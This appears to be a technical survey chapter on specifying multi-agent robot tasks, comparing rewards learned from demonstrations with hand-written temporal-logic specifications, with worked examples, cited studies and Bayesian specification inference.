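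*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) analyses this kind of game as a stag hunt. The observation implies only that neither robot would gain by switching to the light crate while its partner lifts the heavy one. The other rewards can be anything. The table compares the true rewards with two alternatives from the paper, giving A's reward first.

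| A's choice, B's choice | True rewards | "Heavy only" | "Split allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, heavy | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Heavy, light | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Light, heavy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Light, light | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both heavy; both light | both heavy | both heavy; either split |

All three sets of rewards fit the recordings perfectly, but they lead to different behaviour when something changes. Suppose B's arm weakens and B can lift only the light crate. Under the true rewards, A should switch to the light crate, which earns it 1 instead of 0, but under both alternatives A should keep trying to lift the heavy one.

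Conversely, one reward function can have several equilibria. A designer could recover the true rewards exactly, train a new team on them, and still get two robots that always lift the light crate, for a reward of 1 each instead of 3. Single-agent IRL doesn't have this problem, because all optimal policies for a given reward function have the same expected return.

Freihaut and Ramponi judge a recovered policy by its Nash imitation gap. This is the Nash gap from the previous section, calculated with the true rewards, but using the largest gain any one agent could make instead of the sum of the gains. If a team trained on the "split allowed" rewards settles on heavy for A and light for B, the gap is 3, because B could earn 3 by switching. If the team settles on two robots lifting the light crate, the gap is 0. So the measure detects unstable behaviour but doesn't penalise a poor equilibrium.

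Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only reward functions compatible with every equilibrium of the original game, but point out that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

### Experts who sometimes choose the worse action

Mistakes are informative. In an entropy-regularised game, each agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, weighted by a temperature, so it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(expected reward / temperature). With a temperature of 2 for A and 1 for B, A picks the heavy crate 78% of the time and B picks it 89% of the time.

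Suppose the designer knows these temperatures and knows that both robots have the same rewards. From A's frequencies she can calculate that the heavy crate is worth 2.58 more to A than the light one, on average over B's choices. For B the figure is 2.14. Let m be what a robot gains by matching a partner who chose heavy, and n what it gains by matching a partner who chose light. Then

0.89m − 0.11n = 2.58 and 0.78m − 0.22n = 2.14,

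which gives m ≈ 3 and n ≈ 1. These are the true values. The "heavy only" rewards have m = 2 and n = −1, and the "split allowed" rewards have m = 0 and n = −9, so she can rule out both.

She still can't recover the rewards themselves. If each robot earned 5 more whenever its partner picked light, m, n and all the frequencies would stay the same, because neither robot can influence its partner's choice. But lifting the light crate together would then be worth 6 to each robot, twice as much as lifting the heavy one. So she can't tell from the recordings which crate the team should lift.

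Freihaut and Ramponi also present entropy regularisation as a way to guarantee a single equilibrium. It does so in this game at these temperatures, but not at low ones. When both temperatures are 0.25, the robots almost always pick heavy in one equilibrium under the true rewards, while in another each picks heavy only about 3% of the time.

Stronger assumptions can make the rewards identifiable. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and gives conditions under which the observed behaviour yields enough independent equations to determine the reward. When those conditions fail, the method returns a set of possible reward functions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) covers competitive games where the temperature is also unknown. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so the method must fix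 the scale by convention.

Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards in a zero-sum game are identifiable up to a constant if they are also a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. But a team's rewards often can't be written this way. For example, two robots that want to use a corridor do well if either enters alone and badly if both enter, and no sum of separate rewards for each robot's move can express that.

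*MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards from recorded social behaviour. It restricts them differently, by letting each agent's reward depend only on the state it arrives in. For a robot in the parcel task, this reduces the unknowns to 36, one per joint position. But such a reward could not express the door rule unless the state recorded whether A had pressed the plate.

### Recovering only what matters for strategy

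In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) try to learn a reward that leads to good decisions, rather than the exact reward. They study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader knows its own rewards and has to learn the follower's. A learned reward is good enough if a leader who plans with it does nearly as well as one who knows the follower's true reward.

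Suppose B leads and A follows in the crate example, and B always picks heavy. B can then learn m but not n from A's frequencies, so B can't predict how A would respond if B switched to the light crate. If B picks light for a while, B can learn n as well, and can then predict A's response to anything B might do. The 5 that the designer couldn't detect doesn't affect what A does, so it makes no difference to B's plans.

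Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching a fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even with unlimited data. In some games, if the leader sticks to any single policy, no algorithm can guarantee a better than even chance of reducing the leader's loss below a certain positive amount. They therefore have the leader vary its policy, each time choosing the one that should draw the most informative response from the follower. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The guarantee requires preliminary exploration, whose length can grow exponentially with how sharply the follower responds to reward.

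The algorithm was tested on a simulated wildlife reserve, where the leader is a ranger patrol and the follower a poacher. It roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, some of which had the advantage of observing a precomputed equilibrium. The theory covers only two players who each choose once per round. Games that unfold over many states, like the parcel task, remain an open problem.

With ordinary demonstrations, the designer is like the passive observer. To learn how the experts would respond to a different partner, she would have to pair them with one. R2BC does this to some extent with its half-trained teammates, though Mattson and colleagues trained policies and did not infer rewards.

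### The lava world

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that a learned reward can also fail with a single agent when the environment changes slightly. Their agent moves on a grid and should reach a charging tile without touching lava. They used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward from demonstrations, based on three features: whether the agent is on lava, on a charging tile, or wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximises this reward avoids the lava and recharges. When they removed only the top-left charging tile, the path with the highest discounted reward went through lava, even though a safe path existed.

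For example, suppose reaching a charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, while stepping on lava gives a reward of −4. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by the discount factor to the power t. The top-left charger is four steps away. The other is four steps away through lava, or ten by a safe detour.

| Path | Value at discount 0.69 | Value at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| To the top-left charger, no lava | 2.27 | 6.56 |
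| To the other charger, lava at step 2 | 0.36 | 3.32 |
| To the other charger by the detour | 0.24 | 3.49 |

While the top-left charger exists, the agent goes there. Once it is gone, the short path through lava earns more reward than the detour, and the lava penalty would have to be above about 4.25 to produce the right path. In the original world any penalty above zero would have produced the right path, so the agent's success there is no evidence that the penalty is large enough.

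Raising the discount factor to 0.9 makes the detour the better choice, but if the detour were one step longer, its value would fall to 3.14 and the agent would enter the lava again. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that other discount factors can avoid the failure in their example, but object that somebody would have to supervise the adjustment, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

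The formula "never touch lava, and reach a charger at some point" doesn't have this weakness. A path through lava fails it however long the detour is. The comparison flatters the formula somewhat, because in their experiment the robot already had this formula before learning began, and the program inferred only an extra rule about not recharging while wet. So the example sets a learned reward against a written specification. It still shows that a reward can reproduce the demonstrated behaviour and misrepresent the task. (A later section takes up methods that infer constraints from games.)

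### Adding two learned rewards

Suppose the designer learns one reward function from demonstrations of recharging and another from demonstrations of avoiding lava, then adds them to get a robot that does both. Multiplying a reward function by 2 doesn't change which policies are best for it, so a lava penalty of 8 represents the task of avoiding lava exactly as well as a penalty of 4. But once the rewards are added, the robot walks through the lava if the penalty is 4. If the penalty is 8, the lava path is worth −1.54 and the robot takes the detour.

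Maximum-entropy IRL produces a definite scale, but that scale reflects how consistent the demonstrator was. If someone repeatedly chooses between two paths that differ only in one lava tile, and takes the safe path 90% of the time, the method infers a penalty of ln 9, or about 2.2. If she takes it 99% of the time, the penalty is about 4.6. A careless demonstrator would therefore make the lava rule count for less in the total reward, however important the rule is.

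With several agents, a scale has to be chosen for each agent's learned reward, and the choice for one agent can change how the others behave too. The crate example shows this if, on top of the true rewards, a robot earns a second reward for saving battery whenever it picks the light crate. If this reward is 1 for both robots, lifting the heavy crate together is still an equilibrium, because a robot that switched would get 1 instead of 3. If the second reward is instead learned as 4 for A and 1 for B, A prefers the light crate whatever B does. B's best response is then the light crate too, which gives it a total of 2, whereas it would have had 3 if both had lifted the heavy one.

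Researchers have developed more careful ways to combine rewards than adding them. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the methods available when they wrote could express only "do both" or "do either", and a policy built with "do both" might still enter the lava. Formulas can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" without any weights.

### What rewards can express

The weights that cause this trouble are also the main argument for rewards. In the intersection task of Haynam and colleagues, a car earns 2 for reaching its destination and loses 4 for a collision. Suppose it can either wait forever or force its way through with a 60% chance of a crash. Going has an expected reward of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.6, so the car waits. A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying "arrive and never collide" would go, because waiting forever is certain to fail the specification, which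 doesn't distinguish between never arriving and crashing. The designer could fix this by ranking or weighting her requirements, but then she would have to choose numbers again.

Rewards also handle matters of degree directly, such as speed, comfort or energy use. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest replacing "run as fast as possible" with the yes-or-no task "win the race", which encourages speed because every step carries some risk of losing. With a 1% risk per step, a runner who needs 50 steps wins with probability 0.61, and one who needs 40 steps wins with probability 0.67. But this works only when the environment makes delay risky. If robots A and B can take as long as they like, they have no reason under the specification to fetch the parcel quickly.

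Rewards can also be learned without propositions such as `press_A`, which somebody has to choose before a program can infer a formula. MA-AIRL learned its rewards with neural networks from the agents' states and actions. This advantage comes from the networks, though, and other rewards can still depend on hand-chosen features. The lava reward used three, including "is wet", which gave the agent a memory of having touched water. Bergerault and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the relevant features in advance. A designer can inspect a reward with three weights and see that the lava penalty looks low, but she would probably discover the same fault in a network only by watching the robots.

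## What does a hand-written specification offer, and where does it fail?

A designer who writes the specification by hand does not have to infer it from behaviour, and she can set requirements for situations that no demonstrator would enter on purpose. The formulas so far have all named robots A and B. With twenty robots, she would rather write that any three may perform a task, or that none may lose radio contact, and newer specification languages allow this.

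### Four ways to write for a group

The table gives one requirement in each of four styles, in simplified notation.

| Style | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One specification per agent (here B's) | A presses the plate while B keeps out of the doorway, and then B gets the parcel | `(achieve press_A ensuring not through_B); achieve parcel_B` |
| One specification for the team | The robots are never in the corridor together | `always not (corridor_A and corridor_B)` |
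| Counting | At least three robots that can deliver visit village 1 within 25 time units | `<eventually[0,25] in_village_1, Delivery, 3>` |
| A changing graph | Every robot always has at least three charged neighbours in radio range | `for every agent: always In[3 or more] charged` |

B's formula is written in SPECTRL, a small language in which "achieve" means eventually, "ensuring" means always, and the semicolon means "and then". *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses SPECTRL to give each agent its own goal. A might have the simpler goal `achieve press_A`. Separate goals can conflict, which matters if the agents belong to different people.

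The counting formula comes from CaTL+, a logic that *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (Liu, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with four ground vehicles and two drones in an earthquake zone. The logic's basic unit combines a formula about one agent, a capability and a number. It holds if at least that many agents with the capability satisfy the formula, no matter which agents they are. "At most one ground vehicle on the bridge" is therefore written as "not at least two ground vehicles on the bridge".

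The position of "eventually" matters. In the table it is inside the brackets, so three robots that visit the village at moments 10, 15 and 20 satisfy the requirement. If the designer moves it outside, all three must be in the village at the same moment. Two earlier counting logics could express only the version with simultaneous visits, which would make a robot that had dropped its supplies wait for the others. The part inside the brackets can describe only one agent, so coordination has to go outside. If A is the only robot with the capability "press" and B the only one with "carry", the door rule becomes `(not <in_doorway, carry, 1>) until <on_plate, press, 1>`. (CensusSTL, another two-layer logic of this kind, serves mainly for inferring formulas from data, and a later section takes it up.)

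The last formula uses STL-GO, which adds graphs to signal temporal logic. The agents are the nodes, and an edge can mean that one agent can hear, see or give orders to another. The edges change as the agents move, and several graphs can exist at once. The operator `In` counts the neighbours with an edge into an agent that satisfy some property. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that to express the same requirement without `In`, the designer must list, for each agent, every set of three others that might be its neighbours. That is 840 sets for ten robots and 19,380 for twenty.

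### From formula to behaviour

A formula only sorts traces into successes and failures. To get behaviour from it, a program turns it into an automaton and then combines the automaton with the environment. Each state of this product pairs the robots' positions with the automaton's state. The parcel task has 36 joint positions and a four-state automaton, so its product has 144 states. As with a reward machine, the added state supplies the memory that the door rule needs, so the designer can give a reward of 1 for reaching "done" and use an ordinary planner or learner to find the behaviour. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

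Discounting can make a learner prefer a faster route to one that is more likely to succeed. Suppose a short route takes 4 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a careful one takes 12 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.98, the short route is worth 0.83 and the careful one 0.78, so the learner chooses the short route. Almanac, an algorithm by Hammond and colleagues, avoids this by discounting only when a reward arrives, so a long wait doesn't reduce the reward's value.

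Almanac uses LTL in its original form, on endless traces, where a task might be for A to keep returning to the plate forever. The automaton accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often, and the learner gets a reward on each pass. A robot that returns ten times and then stops fails the task but still collects some reward. At a discount rate of 0.9 it gets 65% of what a robot that never stops would get, and at 0.999 it gets 1%. The rate must therefore be close enough to 1 to make stopping unattractive. Hammond and colleagues prove that such a rate always exists, but how close to 1 it must be depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know.

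The learner tracks only the current state of the environment and of each automaton, instead of building the whole product. Every agent's policy takes all of these states as input, so each robot needs the positions of the others.

### What Almanac guarantees

Almanac's joint policy converges to an optimum of the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, up to an error term, if eight conditions hold and the discount rate is suitable. The error term is zero if the policies can represent what they need to.

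The optimum it reaches depends on what the agents store. If each agent stores only its own policy, the optimum may be local, meaning that no agent can improve the sum by changing its own policy alone. For example, two robots may always lift the light crate even though the heavy one is worth more, because neither gains by switching alone. To guarantee the global optimum, every agent must store the whole team's policy and share a source of random numbers with the others, so that they all draw the same joint action and each carries out its part. This takes more memory and computation.

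One of the conditions is that the team can get from any state of the product to any other, whatever policy it follows. Read strictly, this condition excludes the parcel task, because its automaton can't leave "failed" once it enters that state. Any rule of the form "never do this" has the same effect.

The guarantee also assumes that training never ends. Hammond and colleagues tested 5,000 episodes of training on randomly generated games with one to five agents, up to 512 states, and one or two formulas. They compared the results with the true optimum, which they calculated using PRISM, a program that verifies probabilistic systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shortfall ranged from 0.01 to 0.54 depending on the size of the problem, with a mean of about 0.21 over all 75 combinations. A designer who needs the door rule to hold 99% of the time could not rely on results like these. PRISM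 ran out of memory or time on the larger games, so the researchers could not check the results for those games.

### Four cars with incompatible goals

Almanac's agents all try to maximize the same weighted sum. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider agents that each try to satisfy only their own specification. The example is four cars at an intersection. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars, and the green and orange cars each have the goal of crossing before the black one. The blue car's goal is to cross before the black car and stay at least a car length ahead of the green and orange cars. All four must avoid crashes.

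The four goals cannot all be met, but three can if the black car stays where it is and the others cross. With equal weights, Almanac's objective would favour this outcome, which is sensible if one designer controls all the cars. If the black car has its own driver, the arrangement fails because there is always a gap behind the blue car that the black car can move into.

The algorithm of Jothimurugan and colleagues searches for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own probability of success by more than ε by deviating alone. Among these equilibria, it gives priority to those with high social welfare, the agents' average probability of success. It first treats the agents as one team, trains joint policies for different subsets of the goals, and ranks the policies by welfare. It then goes down the list and tests whether the other agents could punish a deviating agent enough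 to make deviation pointless. For this test, it solves a two-player game for each agent, in which that agent tries to satisfy its specification and all the others try to stop it. In the example, the algorithm rejects the plan that leaves out black and chooses one in which blue and black reach their goals.

If the algorithm returns a joint policy, that policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − p, where the designer chooses both ε and p. The environment must have finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, and the designer needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited. The agents must be able to see each other's actions, since otherwise they couldn't tell whom to punish. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and any equilibrium it does find may not be the best one.

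The table shows the average share of goals met in four versions of the intersection. The second method learns a model of the game and solves it step by step. The third adapts the reward-machine algorithm that Neary and colleagues built for cooperative teams.

| Version | Jothimurugan and colleagues | Learned model | Cooperative reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four cars described above | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
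| The same, but blue need not keep its distance | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Three cars with compatible goals | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Five cars | 0.58 | 0.05 | no result in 24 hours |

When the goals were compatible, the learned model gave the better result, though it finished only four of its ten runs. The reward-machine method often produced policies far from an equilibrium. In the four-car example, some agent could gain 0.22 in probability by deviating. In the version where blue doesn't have to keep its distance, three cars could succeed if blue waited in the middle of the intersection for the two behind it. The algorithm never generated that plan because it builds candidates from the structure of the specifications, and blue's specification doesn't include waiting.

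The equilibrium also depends on threats of punishment. A Nash equilibrium requires that the other agents would carry out a punishment, but not that they would want to. Human drivers, for example, might not block an intersection to punish another driver.

### Plans for a known world

When the environment's dynamics are known in advance, a planner can provide stronger guarantees. Liu and colleagues search for a plan that maximises robustness, the margin by which a formula holds. If the final margin is positive, the plan satisfies the formula.

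*Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) translates STL-GO formulas into constraints for two kinds of solver and proves that the resulting plans satisfy the formulas. The proof assumes that a central planner fixes every move in advance and knows exactly how a deterministic world behaves, so the guarantee no longer holds if wind pushes a drone off its planned path.

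Even then, the guarantee covers the formula as the logic defines it. In a footnote, Paul and colleagues define "eventually" as false and "always" as true when a time interval runs past the end of the plan. Suppose a designer requires robots to stay in contact for ten moments after an alarm, and the alarm comes five moments before the plan ends. The requirement then holds even if the robots lose contact at once. If she instead requires a robot to respond within ten moments, the requirement fails even if one responds immediately.

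### How well do people read formulas?

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested researchers and learners on LTL in three written surveys and one round in which people talked through their reasoning. They turned formulas into English, turned English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Participants made the most errors when turning English into formulas, which is what a designer has to do. Recurring mistakes included leaving out an "always" that the English implied, and assuming that "p until q" can hold even if q never happens. The second mistake is the confusion between "until" and "release" that would change the door rule.

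Checking a finished specification is also hard. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. On average they answered correctly 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve what they were shown, so they did significantly worse on invalid specifications, which a reviewer is meant to catch, than on valid ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were the most overconfident.

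These results weaken one of the main arguments for specifications, that people can read them. They don't show that people would do better with a reward function or a neural network, since neither study made that comparison. Both studies used ordinary LTL and STL. Formulas that count agents or refer to graphs allow further mistakes, such as putting "eventually" on the wrong side of a bracket.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

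A formula can be correct but incomplete. In Liu and colleagues' earthquake example, all six vehicles must pick up supplies within 8 time units, three must deliver to village 1 within 25, and three must deliver to village 2 within 25. The formulas express "deliver" as visiting the village but don't require the visit to come after the pick-up, so a vehicle that flew over the village empty and collected its supplies afterwards would count. They also don't require the two groups of three to be different vehicles, so one that visited both villages would count twice. The map and the time limits may still rule out such plans in practice.

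A rule of the form "if X happens, do Y" can be satisfied by preventing X. Paul and colleagues give a search-and-rescue rule under which a locator drone must assign a rescuer once some locator has sensed an emergency. On its own, this rule allows locators to stay away from emergencies, so their mission description also requires that a locator sense every emergency in time.

The designer's original three formulas also leave out speed, as formulas often do. Hammond and colleagues consider this mostly an advantage, but they have Almanac learn a second set of values that reward speed. It uses these only to choose between policies that satisfy the formulas equally well.

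Adding a margin doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Suppose the radio range is 10 metres and a robot must have three neighbours in range. One robot has neighbours at 2, 3 and 6 metres, and another has neighbours at 2, 3, 6, 6.5 and 7 metres. The usual margin depends only on the third-nearest neighbour, so both robots score 4. If each robot's nearest neighbour breaks down, the first robot violates the rule but the second doesn't. In their work on quantitative semantics, Paul and colleagues propose scores that can reflect how many spare neighbours a robot has, but a designer has to know that she wants such a score.

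### Faulty sensors

All the guarantees above depend on the program having the correct truth values for the propositions. Parac and colleagues' warning about detection errors applies to a written specification too, because an automaton's state depends on its earlier readings. Suppose the plate's sensor wrongly reports a press in 1% of readings. In run 3, where A never touches the plate, the automaton takes seven readings up to the moment B enters the doorway. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is about 7%. If one is, the automaton moves to "open" and counts the run as a success, although B has forced the door.

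The opposite error, a missed reading, makes good runs count as failures. In run 2, A is on the plate for a single moment, so one missed reading is enough. In run 1, A stays on the plate, so the sensor would have to miss two readings in a row. A designer who knows this might prefer run 1, but her formulas don't express that preference.

### Rules that cannot all hold

The designer may also write rules that can't all be satisfied. Suppose she adds a fourth rule to the parcel task, that B must have the parcel by moment 4. B needs four moves to reach the store, so it has to enter the corridor at moment 1. A needs three moves to reach the plate and must be there by moment 3, so it has to enter the corridor at moment 1 too. The corridor rule forbids this, so no plan can satisfy all four rules.

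With equal weights, a learner that maximises the weighted sum can satisfy three of the four rules by having the robots miss the deadline, share the corridor, or leave A behind while B forces the door. All three options score the same, though the designer would surely want the robots to miss the deadline. To get that outcome, she has to notice the conflict and give the deadline a lower weight. A learner that meets three of the four rules might be facing an impossible task, or it might need more training.

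### Can language models do the writing?

Language models can translate much ordinary English into formal languages. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) use this ability in genRTEC, a method for writing the rules of negotiations, votes and debates between agents. They chose language models partly because learning these rules from data requires labelled examples, such as cases of agents breaking a norm, and few exist.

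The output is written in the language of the Run-Time Event Calculus, which describes how events start and end periods in which something is true. A monitoring program can use it to work out, as messages arrive, what each agent is permitted or obliged to do and whether it has broken a rule. In the voting protocol, for example, the chair may not close the ballot before a set time.

The prompts explain the language, show two worked examples for each of its two kinds of definition, and list the actions agents can take. The user then describes one concept at a time in English, and the model turns each description into rules without any feedback. Kouvaras and colleagues tried three leading models on three protocols for agents and four other applications, including ship monitoring and clinical guidelines. They ran each generated specification on the same data as a hand-written one and compared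 the periods the two produced, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious periods. They also measured how closely the texts matched, to estimate how much correction a person would have to do. They report high predictive accuracy and no loss of speed. For two of the more intricate descriptions in the debating protocol, the generated rules were identical to the hand-written ones.

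But the English descriptions were already very precise. In one, a claim is proper as long as the speaker has neither an explicit nor an unconfirmed premise about the proposition. Kouvaras and colleagues found that it helped to number the conditions and to state exactly when each property starts and stops. The user also had to warn the model when one definition relied on a later one, because otherwise the model tended to produce inconsistent rules. She no longer needs to know the formal language, but still has to decide what every rule is. And because the model's rules were compared with the hand-written specification, a requirement that the specification's writers had forgotten would not have counted as an error. Someone also has to read the model's rules, and will face the difficulties that Siu, Leahy and Mann measured.

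### Written rules for tool-using agents

Language models can also be the agents that must follow the rules. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write temporal rules for models that use tools such as a file search. The models in their experiments work alone, so the results don't bear directly on teams. A trace here is the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. One rule might require the model to search before it answers, and another that every file or function named in the answer has appeared in some tool's output. A model that answers from memory breaks the second rule, even if its answer is right.

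Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the total weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight of all the rules. In the parcel task, run 3 breaks only the door rule. It scores 0.67 if the three rules have equal weights and 0.33 if the door rule counts four times as much as each of the others. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the weights strongly affect the score and that the logic doesn't determine them.

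A program can also check the rules before each tool call and block a call that would break one. In the parcel task, it could stop B in front of the locked door. It could not enforce `eventually parcel_B` this way, because B might still fetch the parcel until the episode ends. Elkoussy and Perez wait until the end to check such rules.

The tests covered seven models and twelve kinds of procedure, which required between 2 and 50 tool calls. When the program blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it, compliance improved in five of the seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave four models their worst results because they had no chance to recover.

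Elkoussy and Perez then used the score as a reward to train a small model. On kinds of procedure it had not seen in training, its answer accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. The reward also included the correctness of the answer and the similarity of the trace to a correct one, so we cannot attribute the gains to the rules alone.

For each task in these experiments, a program carried out the procedure correctly and a second step turned the recorded trace into rules, so nobody wrote them one by one. The rules cover which tools to call, how often, with what arguments and in what order. This method is quick, but it can turn an incidental detail of one recording into a requirement. If the program had recorded only run 1 of the parcel task, a rule about the order of moves might require A to enter the corridor first, and run 2 would then count as a violation.

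## How do demonstrations count as evidence for a specification?

A program that infers a specification has to tell requirements from incidental details, such as which robot left the depot first. One way is to compare the recording with random behaviour. A few demonstrations that satisfy a rule are strong evidence for it if an agent acting at random would almost never satisfy it, but weak evidence if such an agent nearly always would.

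Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They derived it for one demonstrator, and all the experiments below have one demonstrator too. (A later section takes up joint traces.)

### From a success rate to a likelihood

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate specification given the recordings is proportional to its prior, which is its probability before seeing them, times its likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that somebody attempting that specification would have produced those recordings, so calculating it requires a model of the demonstrator. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator succeeds at some average rate p. Apart from that, they treat each trace as being as likely as it would be under random actions. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most uncertain distribution consistent with what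 is known.

For example, suppose a robot turns left or right at three junctions, and two of the eight possible routes lead to a charger. A robot that turns at random takes each route with probability 12.5%. If a demonstrator reaches the charger 90% of the time, the model assigns a probability of 45% to each of the two routes that lead there and about 1.7% to each of the other six.

In general, let w(ξ) be the product of the environment's transition probabilities along a trace ξ. The model then has the form

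Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z,

where φ(ξ) is 1 if the trace satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't, λ measures how strongly the demonstrator favours success, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With ordinary rewards, a program has to find such weights numerically. Here the exponential takes only two values, e^λ for success and 1 for failure, so we can solve for it directly. Let W₁ be the total weight of all successful traces and W₀ that of all failed ones. Successes must have total probability p and failures 1 − p:

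e^λ · W₁ / Z = p and W₀ / Z = 1 − p.

A successful trace therefore has probability w(ξ) · p / W₁, and a failed one w(ξ) · (1 − p) / W₀. A random agent would produce the trace with probability r(ξ) = w(ξ) / (W₁ + W₀), and it would satisfy the specification with probability q = W₁ / (W₁ + W₀). This q is the random-satisfaction probability. Substituting it gives

Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · p/q for a success, and r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) for a failure.

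In the junction example, a good route gets 1/8 × 0.9/0.25 = 0.45, as before.

To get the likelihood of N independent demonstrations, we multiply their probabilities, or equivalently add the logarithms. The terms in r(ξ) are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the comparison. What remains is the candidate's score:

score = N · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, one with probability p of heads and the other with probability q. It is zero when p = q and grows as p and q move apart. The program needs only these two numbers for each candidate, and it estimates p as the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the candidate. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, points out that the designer can also set p by hand, which helps when there are few demonstrations.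 After two successes and no failures, for example, the estimate is 1, which would imply that a later failure is impossible.

The formula gives a specification and its negation the same score. Suppose ten runs all avoid lava, which a random agent would do 5% of the time. "Avoid lava" then scores 30, but so does "touch lava", because no run touches lava and a random agent would do so 95% of the time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as a random agent, and exclude any candidate for which p is below q.

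### When a candidate with a failure wins

The table compares three candidates on the same ten demonstrations.

| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random-satisfaction probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0.05 | 30.0 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 38.2 |

A scores 10 ln 2 = 6.9 and B scores 10 ln 20 = 30.0. For C, the nine successes contribute 9 ln(0.9/0.01) = 40.5 and the failure contributes ln(0.1/0.99) = −2.3, for a total of 38.2. C scores higher than B despite the failure because each success adds 4.5 under C and only 3.0 under B. Nine successes in ten tries are plausible for a demonstrator who is attempting C and very unlikely for one who isn't.

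If all three candidates were equally plausible beforehand, C is now about 3,800 times as probable as B. C would still score highest with two failures (31.9) but not with three (26.2). Nobody has to label the failed runs, because the program works out which runs would fail under each candidate.

Even perfect demonstrations give little evidence for a rule that a random agent would rarely break. If the only lava is in a far corner, a random agent might avoid it 98% of the time. Ten perfect demonstrations then give "avoid lava" a score of 0.2, making it only 1.2 times as probable as no rule. A designer who wants the program to infer a prohibition should therefore demonstrate the task somewhere a careless robot would violate that prohibition.

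### Why the narrowest specification wins

Any run that recharges within 20 steps also recharges within 50, so the 20-step specification is contained in the 50-step one. When one specification contains another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower one scores at least as high. The proof has two steps:

1. The random-satisfaction probability is a sum over the traces in the specification. Removing traces can't increase it, so the narrower specification has the smaller q, or the same one.
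2. Both specifications have the same p. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative as long as q is below p. The score therefore falls as q rises, reaching zero at q = p, and beyond that point the candidate is excluded. So a smaller q never lowers the score.

(Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues print the inequality for the second step the wrong way round in their Lemma 2, but their proof gives the direction used here.)

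According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, this generalises the size principle from research on how people learn concepts. Someone told that 10, 30 and 70 are examples of a concept will probably guess "multiples of ten", even though "whole numbers" fits too.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies similar reasoning to prohibitions. Forbidding a state, an action or a feature removes traces that the demonstrator could have produced, which makes the rest more likely. The method selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely.

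The theorem also shows that the score can favor a specification narrower than the one the designer intended. Suppose the candidates include the specification that allows only runs 1 and 2. No narrower specification allows both runs, so it scores at least as high as every other specification they both satisfy, including the designer's. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. If ten runs each take between 12 and 20 steps to reach a charger, "recharge within 20 steps" scores higher than "recharge eventually", even if the demonstrator had no deadline in mind.

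The designer can leave such candidates out of the concept class or give them a low prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests thinking of the problem as data compression, in which a message first describes the specification and then uses it to describe the demonstrations. A specification that lists the recorded runs makes the second part short but the first part long. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) consider good priors essential to avoid overfitting but leave open how to set them.

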